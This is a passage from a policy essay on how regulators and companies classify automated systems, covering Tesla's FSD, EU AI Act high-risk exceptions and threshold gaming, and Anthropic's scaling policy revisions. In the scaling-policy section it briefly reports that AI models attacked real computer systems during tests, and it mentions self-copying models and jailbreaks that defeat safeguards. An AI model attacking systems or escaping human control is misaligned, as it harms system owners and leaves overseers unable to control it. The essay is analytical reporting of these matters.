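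The DMV treated Tesla's features as driver assistance, or Level 2, and punished the company for advertising them as something more. It did not find that Tesla had reported the wrong level, so it left open whether a company can test a future driverless system on public roads by calling the current version an assistant.

### Who decides the level in California now

California has since rewritten its rules to address this. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which follows a draft from January 2026, defines a vehicle as autonomous if it can operate at Level 3, 4 or 5 or is "designed with the goal of" doing so. A test vehicle that meets this definition still counts as autonomous when a person monitors it and takes over after failures. To decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, the DMV may rely on any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other agencies and the media.

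The new rules keep SAE's levels and still consider the manufacturer's intentions, but the manufacturer no longer has the final say on what they are. An advertisement promising that the driver doesn't have to do anything could now count as evidence of the level. The DMV would still have to decide whether "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" meets the definition. Tesla could argue that the new name describes a finished product that will always need a driver, while the DMV could point to the company's plans for driverless cars.

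Intent is also a poor guide to what a car will ever be able to do. Tesla said on its website in 2021 that all its new cars had the hardware they would need for full self-driving. In April 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 have computers and cameras that are not good enough for unsupervised driving (Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026)). If Widen and Koopman were right about the level, many of these were Level 4 cars that could never have driven themselves. SAE's definitions allow this because a level does not measure performance, but a buyer would find it baffling.

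### "Level 2+"

Car companies also use the term "Level 2+" for features that do more than keep a car in its lane at a steady speed but still need the driver's supervision. SAE doesn't recognize the term. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2024) calls Tesla's FSD the "poster child" for Level 2+ and proposes that lawmakers define the term, since companies will use it anyway.

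His test is whether the feature can take the car from one road to another. A feature that follows a single road is Level 2, even if it changes lanes. Once it can turn at an intersection or take an exit ramp, it is Level 2+, and the law should treat it like Level 3.

The reasoning is that drivers pay less attention as the automation improves, while supervising it gets harder. A driver waiting to turn left across traffic can't easily tell whether the car has detected an oncoming vehicle, and may find out only when the car pulls out. Koopman thinks the car will have to keep itself safe until the driver is ready, which might take 10 or 30 seconds. Level 2 doesn't provide this grace period. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 130 metres in 10 seconds and 400 metres in 30.

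The main advantage of this proposal is that anyone can apply it by watching the car. FSD would fall in the stricter class whatever Tesla said about its intentions. But the classification depends on where the car goes, not on how well it keeps the driver alert, so a company with excellent eye-tracking cameras would have the same duties as one with none. The proposal would also leave plain lane-keeping in the lighter class, although Koopman notes that people have died using it. He hopes that better driver monitoring and limits on where such features will switch on can reduce that danger.

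In a 2022 post on the same blog, Koopman argued that no government should write SAE levels into its safety regulations. His later proposal is a compromise. American bills were already using the levels, and he thought the quickest improvement was to move one group of products into a stricter class.

### How far the levels are to blame

SAE has a good defence against part of the criticism. Its standard recommends against the terms "self-driving" and "autonomous" because people use them inconsistently, so Tesla's product name uses a term that SAE had advised against. The DMV's case was about that name and "Autopilot", neither of which is a level. The wording that Uber exploited comes from a statute that California passed in 2012, before SAE had published any levels. Companies could have exploited that wording and chosen misleading names even if J3016 had never existed.

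However, SAE can't treat every legal use of the levels as a misuse, because it wanted J3016 to be useful in law, the media and public discussion as well as in engineering. It also made the level depend on something the manufacturer knows best and has reason to misstate once the law attaches duties to it. J3016's disclaimer that it imposes no requirements doesn't help a regulator who has used the levels for a purpose SAE suggested.

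Lawmakers bear more of the responsibility, because they added the duties without making clear who would check the classification. They could also have regulated specific functions directly. Koopman points to UN Regulation No. 157, which does this for automated lane keeping. It lets drivers take their eyes off the road in slow traffic and never mentions an SAE level.

The evidence therefore supports the complaint that Tesla used the Level 2 label to avoid rules that more than 60 other companies followed. The label was hard to disprove because SAE bases a system's level on what its maker intended it to do. Product names confused customers more than the levels did.

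### What a questionnaire would have caught

Tesla answered questions about FSD in letters and emails to the DMV, and those answers show how a company might complete a form. Widen and Koopman went through the released correspondence and found no unambiguous statement that the beta was Level 2. The first two columns of the table follow their reading, and the third gives a question that would have been harder to avoid.

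| What Tesla wrote | What it left open | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| It would not deploy any autonomous feature without a permit | Whether a "test" with customers is a deployment | How many people outside the company are using the feature today? |
| The feature's abilities "firmly root the vehicle" in Level 2 (20 November 2020) | What Tesla was designing the feature to become | Do you intend any later version to work without a supervising driver? |
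| The final release to the general public would be Level 2 (14 December 2020) | The level of the beta, and whether a final release would ever come | What level is the version that customers are using now, and why? |

The question about later versions is the most useful. By answering "yes", Tesla would have conceded most of the argument that FSD was Level 4, and the DMV could have compared a "no" with the website. The question about numbers would also have helped, because Tesla wrote of a "small handful" of drivers outside the company in November 2020, and ten months later there were reportedly about 2,000.

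The same company would still have supplied the answers. It could have written that it had "no current plans" for a driverless version, or that its plans depended on regulators. Although a form can't make a company honest about its intentions, it can limit such evasions by requiring a yes or no and by making the company correct any answer that later becomes untrue.

More information might not have changed the outcome much. Tesla's advertising was public, and outside experts had compared it with the company's letters by September 2021. The DMV lacked a rule that clearly covered customers using a supervised beta. The advertising in question began in May 2021, and the decision of December 2025, more than four years later, still didn't settle the classification. A questionnaire would have shortened the argument about what Tesla was claiming, but probably not the one about whether the testing rules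 applied.

A form also has to reach the right companies. California's new rules require makers of autonomous vehicles to describe a safety case, covering such things as how they test the system, what they do after an incident and, for driverless cars, how long messages take to reach remote staff. But a company that classifies its product as driver assistance doesn't have to provide any of this unless the DMV challenges the classification. Regulators could fix this by putting a few questions, including those in the table, to every company whose product both steers and controls speed, before anyone decides the product's level.

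### AI developers that classify themselves

An AI developer can face the same two audiences as Tesla, customers and regulators. The maker of the hiring agent might tell employers that the agent does the work of three recruiters, and tell a regulator that it only supports the recruiters employers already have. The AI Act limits what the maker could gain from this, because the agent stays in the high-risk class even if a recruiter approves its decisions. A law that borrowed an autonomy scale for agents would be easier to exploit, because the maker could call the agent level 3 instead of level 4 on the grounds that it plans to add a step where the agent consults the recruiter.

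California's revised definition is a sensible model for regulating AI. A regulator should be able to classify an AI system using the developer's advertising, demonstrations and records of actual use, as well as the developer's own description of the system. Regulators should also penalize developers for false or outdated classifications, since Tesla changed a long-standing name only when it faced a month-long ban on selling cars in California.

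Smith observed that beta releases and over-the-air software updates had blurred the line between testing a car and deploying it. AI companies also release previews to large numbers of customers and update their models afterwards. If duties begin only with a final release, a company can avoid them by never declaring its product finished, as Widen and Koopman feared Tesla would do with FSD. The duties should begin when people outside the company start to rely on the system, and the developer should have to classify it again after a major update.

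AI regulators have one advantage over SAE. Many of the abilities that matter for frontier models can be tested, as Astra's were when OpenAI classed it as Critical, so a model's class need not depend on what its developer intended. Testing helps less with products such as the hiring agent, whose class depends on what people use it for. A test can show that a language model ranks CVs well, but most general-purpose models can do that, and only some developers sell them for that purpose.

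## Boundary cases under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a hiring tool by its intended purpose, much as SAE's driving levels classify a system by its design intent. But the Act makes it harder for a developer to tell customers one thing and regulators another, because it defines the purpose by the developer's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. Deciding which purposes are high-risk is more difficult than identifying a tool's purpose.

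The main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026. The Commission scheduled the final version for the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them when they check a developer's classification.

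### Two routes into the class

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is for.

The product route applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an independent body must assess under one of roughly 20 EU product laws. In a lift, for example, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that sends the nearest lift to save waiting time usually would not.

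The European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026 because the original was unclear. A component now has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so features for convenience or efficiency don't have one. But a component without a safety function still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. The waiting-time software would therefore arguably count if a fault in it could make a lift move with its doors open.

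The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The hiring agent is high-risk under this route. A harmful use that is not on the list is not high-risk under this route until the Commission adds it.

### The exceptions

A system with a use listed in Annex III may still not be classed as high-risk, because Article 6(3) lets developers exempt systems that do certain kinds of minor work.

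| Exception | An example the Commission gives |
|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
| (b) Improving the result of completed human work | Polishing a text that a person has already drafted |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Spotting inconsistencies in how a teacher grades |
| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions |

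A system needs to meet only one exception to be exempt, and the developer doesn't also have to show that the system is safe. However, the European Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly, since an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

None of the exceptions apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Sorting people by age isn't necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict how long they will stay in a job would be. The rule covers anyone the system evaluates. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions could otherwise qualify for exception (c), but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

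The Act already relies on a short questionnaire for the systems closest to its boundary. A developer that claims an exception must document its reasoning before it sells the system. The Commission expects the developer to explain the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which exception applies and why the system does no profiling. The developer must also register the system in an EU database, where customers can check the claim. The July 2026 amendments kept this duty but reduced the information required, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. Authorities can ask for the record, overrule the developer, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

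### Four versions of the hiring agent

Suppose the hiring agent's maker also sells a version that only schedules interviews. It compares the recruiter's calendar with the times each applicant has offered, proposes slots and sends reminders. The Commission gives almost exactly this example and exempts it as a narrow procedural task. The exemption applies even though the Commission's version records that an applicant needs a sign language interpreter, because the tool uses this to arrange the interview and not to judge the applicant. The exemption would become doubtful if the tool gave the earliest slots to the applicants with the best CVs, or dropped anyone who took more than two days to reply, because the tool would then affect who gets the job.

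A version that tidies a recruiter's interview notes is harder to classify. If it has no role in evaluating candidates, it falls outside Annex III and needs no exception. Otherwise, the most fitting exception is (b), which covers improving completed human work. Correcting spelling and adding headings would qualify because they don't change the recruiter's opinion.

But suppose the tool cuts three pages of notes down to five lines for a hiring panel. The panel then sees only the remarks that the tool keeps, and an applicant could lose the job because the summary leaves out "learned our software in a week". The Commission lets an exempt tool refine completed work, but not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. Here the recruiter's notes are complete, but the assessment of the applicant is still under way. None of the Commission's examples of exempt recruitment tools relies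 on exception (b), so they don't settle whether this tool is exempt. The summarizing tool is therefore a boundary case, and a maker could create one just by adding a summarize button.

The version that ranks candidates is clearly high-risk. A rank is a value judgement about an applicant, so producing one is more than a procedural task, and recommending particular people is more than a preparatory one. Even if the maker could argue for one of the exceptions, the rule on profiling would still make the tool high-risk, because it uses personal data to predict how well somebody would do the job.

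The last version is a general-purpose agent that can do all three jobs and many other office tasks. Its class depends largely on how the maker presents it. If the maker advertises it for any kind of office work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. A blanket ban on "high-risk uses" in the terms of service won't help if the maker's website shows the agent drawing up a shortlist. The Commission wants any limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the maker publishes.

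A consistent exclusion can work, though. If the maker rules out recruitment everywhere and an employer still uses the agent to rank applicants, the employer could take on the developer's duties because it has changed the system's intended purpose. A firm with 30 employees might not realise that this could happen when it asks its AI office assistant to put some CVs in order.

The maker also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the agent into parts. If linked components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as one system, and it states that this applies to AI agents. The scheduling function therefore loses its exemption inside an agent that also ranks people, though it can keep the exemption if it is genuinely separable and has no effect on the ranking. This prevents an obvious evasion, but one new feature can then bring a whole product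 into the high-risk class.

### Similar tools in different classes

The Commission's recruitment examples include several pairs of similar tools on opposite sides of the line.

| High-risk | Not high-risk | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A tool decides which qualifications a job needs and writes the job description | A tool writes the description from qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Who sets the requirements |
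| A tool searches CVs and online profiles and produces a shortlist | A tool organizes CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Whether the tool selects people |
| An employment agency's tool suggests vacancies to jobseekers | A jobseeker's own tool suggests vacancies | Who controls the tool |
| A tool shows a job advertisement to people chosen by their characteristics and online behaviour | A tool places the advertisement on a website because of the site's content | Whether the tool decides who sees it |

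Most of these distinctions are reasonable. A jobseeker can stop using their own tool, for example, but has no say over the agency's.

The CV database is the least convincing example. A search that finds 200 CVs has to show them in some order, and a recruiter may read only the first 20. Since the Commission doesn't accept ranking as a narrow procedural task, a database that puts the most relevant CVs first might be high-risk while one that lists them alphabetically is exempt. The Commission is also inconsistent in calling the organizing of CVs a narrow procedural task but citing exception (d), which is for preparatory work. The tool is exempt either way, but its developer has to record which exception applies and why.

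### How often the class is unclear

In March 2023 the German organization appliedAI published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a study of 106 systems used in businesses. The systems came from a library compiled in a project with Germany's economics ministry, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). appliedAI classified 18% of the systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found the remaining 40% unclear. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The areas with unclear cases included employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

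The 40% figure is a poor guide to the current law. The EU institutions were still negotiating the Act during the study, so appliedAI worked from their drafts and did not consider the exceptions in Article 6(3), which could have settled some of the unclear cases and created others. The appliedAI Institute also acknowledges that the systems came mainly from industry, that the data lean towards Germany and the EU, and that some cases were unclear partly because it had too little information about the system. The study measured appliedAI's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between experts, who can each be certain and still choose different classes.

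A later study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, found much less uncertainty under the final law. It classified the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German AI start-ups, combining legal expertise with a language model and manual checks. The institute could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11%. Of the other 559, it classed 25.4% as high-risk, 26.3% as having transparency duties and 48.3% as low-risk.

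The high-risk share of the whole sample would be 23% if none of the 69 unclear start-ups were high-risk and 34% if all of them were. This range of 11 percentage points compares with 40 in the earlier study. The final wording may have narrowed the range, but the two studies can't show by how much because their samples and methods differ. The later study also can't show how common high-risk systems are, because it counted only the riskiest use at each start-up.

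A classification can also depend on who makes it. For the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), computer scientists and a legal scholar classified systems together under a draft of the law. The computer scientists could identify some high-risk cases that the legal scholar could not, and vice versa. A small company that lacks either engineers or a lawyer could easily miss such a case.

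In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how employees of one very large company classify AI systems under the final Act. They built a web tool that classifies a system based on the user's answers to a series of questions. Eleven people used it while researchers watched, and another 67 used it alone. Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether EU product law requires an outside assessment. Answering it requires detailed knowledge of many separate laws.

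In the observed sessions, when the tool asked about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system rather than its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result. People also struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development, and the general-purpose hiring agent fits that description well. Ten of the eleven participants answered a follow-up survey, and half of those ten felt confident using the tool on their own.

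The participants brought different systems, so the study shows where people hesitate but not how often two people would classify the same system differently. Schnitzer and colleagues also collected their data before lawmakers rewrote the definition of "safety component", one of the terms that caused trouble.

### The cost of drawing the line late

The Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). Even the draft came 15 weeks late, only 75 days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August. The consultation on it ran until 23 July, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded. The maker of a notes summarizer would have had to comply, or claim an exception, without knowing the Commission's final view.

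The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, prevented this with six days to spare. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It delays the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

Publishing the guidelines on time would probably not have kept the original date, because their lateness was only one cause of the delay. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union cited late guidance in general, missing technical standards, and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026 (European Parliament). The maker of a ranking tool could therefore know that its product was high-risk and still have no standard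 showing how to comply.

The delay mostly harms the people these systems judge. At 40,000 applicants a year, the hiring agent described earlier will reject about 37,000 people without human review during the extra 16 months before its maker has to meet the Act's human oversight requirements. The wait could be much longer for a type and model of system already on the market when the duties begin, because its maker can keep selling it without meeting them until the maker significantly changes the design. A maker that sells its first copy in November 2027 and then leaves the design unchanged could avoid the duties for years.

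### The same test for questionnaires

A questionnaire also needs boundaries that determine who must answer it, which facts are important enough to report, and when an answer is out of date.

A questionnaire's scope is the part most like a class boundary, because developers outside it don't have to answer any questions. California and New York set the scope mainly by computing power, which leaves few doubtful cases. But a questionnaire must also specify what the answers describe. The hiring agent's maker uses another company's language model, and an employer might set its own cut-off score, so "the system" could mean the language model, the hiring agent, or the agent with the employer's cut-off. The first Hiroshima questionnaire left a similar choice open, and organizations chose differently.

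The next boundary is materiality, or how important a fact must be before the developer has to report it. Suppose the maker's test set of 2,000 applications includes 300 from people over 55. The agent rejects 74% of the over-55 applicants (222 of 300) and 69% of the others (1,173 of 1,700). By the usual statistical test, if there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve, so the maker could truthfully answer "no" to "Did you find any significant differences by age?" But if the gap is real and the same share of the 40,000 yearly applicants are over 55, the agent rejects about 300 more of them each year than it would at the younger group's rate.

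The problem doesn't arise if a form requires both the rejection rate and the number of people for each group, because readers can then decide for themselves whether a five-point difference matters. Other questions are harder to answer without judgement, such as the one in Canada's assessment about whether a project is under intense public scrutiny.

Mistakes like these usually do less harm in a questionnaire than in a level scheme. If the maker of the notes summarizer wrongly claims an exemption, it avoids all the high-risk duties, whereas a developer that misreads one question gets only that answer wrong. Canada's tool is different because it turns the answers into a level. But errors in a questionnaire may go uncorrected for longer if, as with the Hiroshima reports, no authority checks the substance of the answers.

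A rule for updates is harder to write, because AI products change often and by small amounts. Suppose the supplier of the hiring agent's language model replaces it four times a year, and each new version changes 2% of the agent's decisions. The maker could reasonably call each change minor, but after two years, up to 16% of decisions could differ from those behind the published answers. A better rule would have the maker rerun the original test after each update and compare the results with those behind the last published answers, instead of with the previous version's. The maker would publish new answers whenever more than a fixed share of decisions, such as 5%, had changed.

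The AI Act has the same difficulty with "significant" design changes, which end the exemption for older products. A maker has a much stronger reason to call a change minor under the Act than under a questionnaire, because admitting a significant change triggers all the high-risk duties, while a questionnaire would only require it to update its answers.

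## Whether thresholds are gamed

With a threshold, a small difference in a product can make a large difference in the developer's duties. A developer whose product is far from the threshold has little reason to game it, but one whose product is just above it can save a good deal of money by changing how the product is measured, described or built so that it falls below.

### What a developer saves by staying below

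The imaginary model described earlier used 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations in training, 2% more than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the duties above the threshold cost €5 million, and each extra 1% of computing power adds €1 million to what the model will earn, a developer that stops at the threshold gives up €2 million in earnings and avoids €5 million in costs. It would gain €3 million overall, and would only have to cut its training text by about 2%, from 15 trillion tokens to just under 14.7 trillion.

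A developer whose best design is 5% above the threshold gains nothing by shrinking the design to get below it, and one whose design is 20% above would lose €15 million. We should therefore expect more models just below the threshold, and fewer in the 5% above it, than there would be without it. The affected range grows with the cost of the duties. If they cost €50 million, a developer 40% above the threshold would still gain €10 million by shrinking its design to get below it.

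The developer could also leave the model unchanged and count less of its training, for instance by calling part of it an abandoned experiment. Or it could describe the model as a tool for a single kind of task. Training a smaller model isn't gaming if the result is less dangerous, but a 2% cut would barely change what the model can do.

Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold by spreading the duties across several thresholds. If the same €5 million in costs came in five steps of €1 million, a developer could save at most €1 million by staying below the next step. The EU's chemicals law similarly spreads duties across tonnage bands.

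### French firms and fuel-economy ratings

Economists look for gaming by counting how many firms or products are on each side of a threshold. If nobody is responding to the threshold, the numbers should change smoothly across it.

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found more than twice as many manufacturing firms with 49 employees as with 50. They fitted an economic model to this pattern and estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The estimated loss depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but the excess of firms at 49 employees is visible in the raw counts.

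Some of those firms had apparently changed the headcount they reported rather than the size of their workforce. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, researchers at France's statistical office, reported in 2010 that the jump at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms put on their tax returns.

Carmakers respond to thresholds too. The US "gas guzzler" tax starts at $1,000 for a car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon and increases in steps for less efficient cars. James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found in *Car Notches* (2012) that more models than expected had ratings just good enough to qualify for a lower tax. Improving a car from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon avoids $1,000 in tax but saves only about 2.4 gallons of fuel over 12,000 miles. Sallee and Slemrod found a similar pattern in the ratings on window stickers, which are rounded to the nearest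 whole number, so carmakers will adjust a car to get a better label even when no tax depends on it.

Japan's rules had a worse effect. The government set fuel-economy targets that became easier in steps as a car's weight increased. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and Sallee compared the actual weights of cars with the smooth distribution they would expect without the steps. They estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, so the rule lost some of its intended fuel savings on these cars.

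A rule for AI could be gamed if it gave lighter duties to systems with a feature that is easy to add. For example, if an autonomy scale put an agent in a lower class whenever a person approves its actions, it would encourage makers to add an approval button, even for users who approve everything without reading it.

Nobody can yet repeat these studies for training compute. The economists had official records of every firm or car model, but leading AI developers usually keep their training compute secret. The AI Act also requires notification only from developers that reach the systemic-risk threshold, so notifications would not reveal a cluster of models just below it. The Commission could look for such a cluster by requesting the technical documentation of models slightly under 10²⁵ operations.

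Governments set the thresholds for French firms and American carmakers, but a frontier developer that writes its own safety policy can also change the thresholds. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose changelog records eight revisions in under three years.

### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes it as the first policy of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It allowed itself to loosen its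 restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the specified tests of autonomy without amending the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe.

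Version 2.0, published the same day, changed several of the rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. The company now had six months between rounds of testing instead of three, and it no longer had to show a sixfold margin. According to Anthropic, the shorter interval had forced teams to test too often to do it well, and the science was not good enough to support a precise margin.

Other changes in version 2.0 made the thresholds less mechanical. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, only more evaluation. An argument that the model was far enough from each threshold replaced tests chosen in advance. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic also widened the emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. But version 2.0 was stricter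 in one respect, since it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each of these changes. A test fixed a year ahead may miss a new danger, or flag a model that isn't dangerous. But an outsider can check whether a company ran a named test every three months, and would find it much harder to disprove the company's argument about how far its model is from a threshold.

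Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic had models at the level below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a serious concession from the company that had made numbered levels popular in AI. A model might be close to helping a novice make a biological weapon but far from automating research, so no single number describes how dangerous it is. Version 2.1 also split the research threshold in two, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and another for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

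On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the next level up, so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

The timing is what one would expect if Anthropic had lowered the standard so that it could meet it. Anthropic's defence was that the main danger at this level came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. Its decision to apply the stronger safeguards is evidence against gaming. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous. It applied them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low,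 although it could have tried to argue that the model was still below the threshold.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold because it could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic replaced the policy.

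### Arguments and Risk Reports instead of levels

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that wording and the implied promise to pause. The new version still uses ASLs to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of safeguards "overly rigid" and asks developers for a strong safety argument instead.

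Williams and Freund point out that the new version also reverses the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding requirements and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from more modest promises and will go further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, if Anthropic develops a model that passes the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it has committed to delaying development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control.

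Two new documents are meant to compensate for the weaker promises. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The other is the Risk Report, which has required contents.

| Part | What Anthropic has to cover |
|---|---|
| Facts | How it chooses which catastrophic dangers to assess; what each danger is; test results and other evidence for each model; the safeguards in place and how well they work; anything else that affects the analysis |
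| Risk analysis | The risk that remains for each danger after safeguards; whether any threshold has been crossed; the overall level of risk; whether and why the benefits justify it; plans for monitoring and reducing it |
| Review of earlier decisions | Any departure from the safeguards in the last report; decisions to use new models inside the company between reports; Roadmap goals that it changed or missed |
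| Comparison with rivals (only when Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and cites it to justify going ahead) | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors'; how this affected its assessment; the benefits of continuing; what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic must also disclose where it has cut something from the public version. By the standards for structured questions described earlier, the list is good at making Anthropic report changes since the last report, but it doesn't require any result in a form that can be compared with another company's.

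The second full report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August and was frank in places. It raised one of the company's risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because its models had attacked real computer systems during tests (SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026)). It also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. As a result, Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company may have been able to be so open partly because admitting this did not oblige it to stop anything.

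Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the research threshold and stated explicitly that Anthropic may still choose to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, changed the research threshold again. It also guaranteed access to a completely uncut Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined it.

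### What the levels did inside the company

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. His account of working under the old version includes evidence for and against capability levels.

In the policy's favour, Karnofsky believes that ASL-3 made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Researchers gave priority to filters against such requests because the policy required something like them. Installing the filters took cooperation from many departments. Some had to fit them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked. The published goal gave them all a reason to cooperate when they had other work. Karnofsky is less sure that this was the best use of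 so much effort.

He thinks the security half of ASL-3 led Anthropic to invest more in security, but that much of the work went into a few measures against theft of the model's weights, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's network. He worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorized access from stealing the weights.

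With the levels above ASL-3, by contrast, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Employees generally understood these levels to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the levels within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection by then unless the company stopped developing AI or slowed down drastically. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have done the company great harm. He doesn't think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of this pressure.

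This fits the incentive described above. ASL-3's requirements were difficult but possible to meet, and Anthropic applied them before it was certain that it had to. The next level's requirements were so expensive that Anthropic would have had reason to argue that even a model well past the threshold was below it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks was more like ASL-3. It delayed some work, but OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of announcing that the model might be Critical.

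Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so his account supports a change he wanted. But admitting that staff felt pressure to play down their models' abilities doesn't flatter the company, and nobody outside it could have observed that pressure. His account is probably the best available evidence of how a threshold with very burdensome consequences affects the people who have to apply it.

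### A commitment dropped before it could bind

Critics reply that if a company drops a commitment when it is about to become burdensome, it was never a commitment. The purpose of setting a threshold in advance was to restrain the company when it would rather go ahead. On this view, the pressure Karnofsky describes was a sign that the policy was working as intended, and the right response would have been to give the decision to someone less exposed to that pressure.

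Williams and Freund also object that people relied on the promise. Some supported Anthropic, or went to work there, partly because they understood that it would stop if it could not make its models safe. The promise did have an exception for when another company had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund note that many people thought the pause commitment was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The exception was also narrower than the new policy, which lets Anthropic be the first to pass a threshold.

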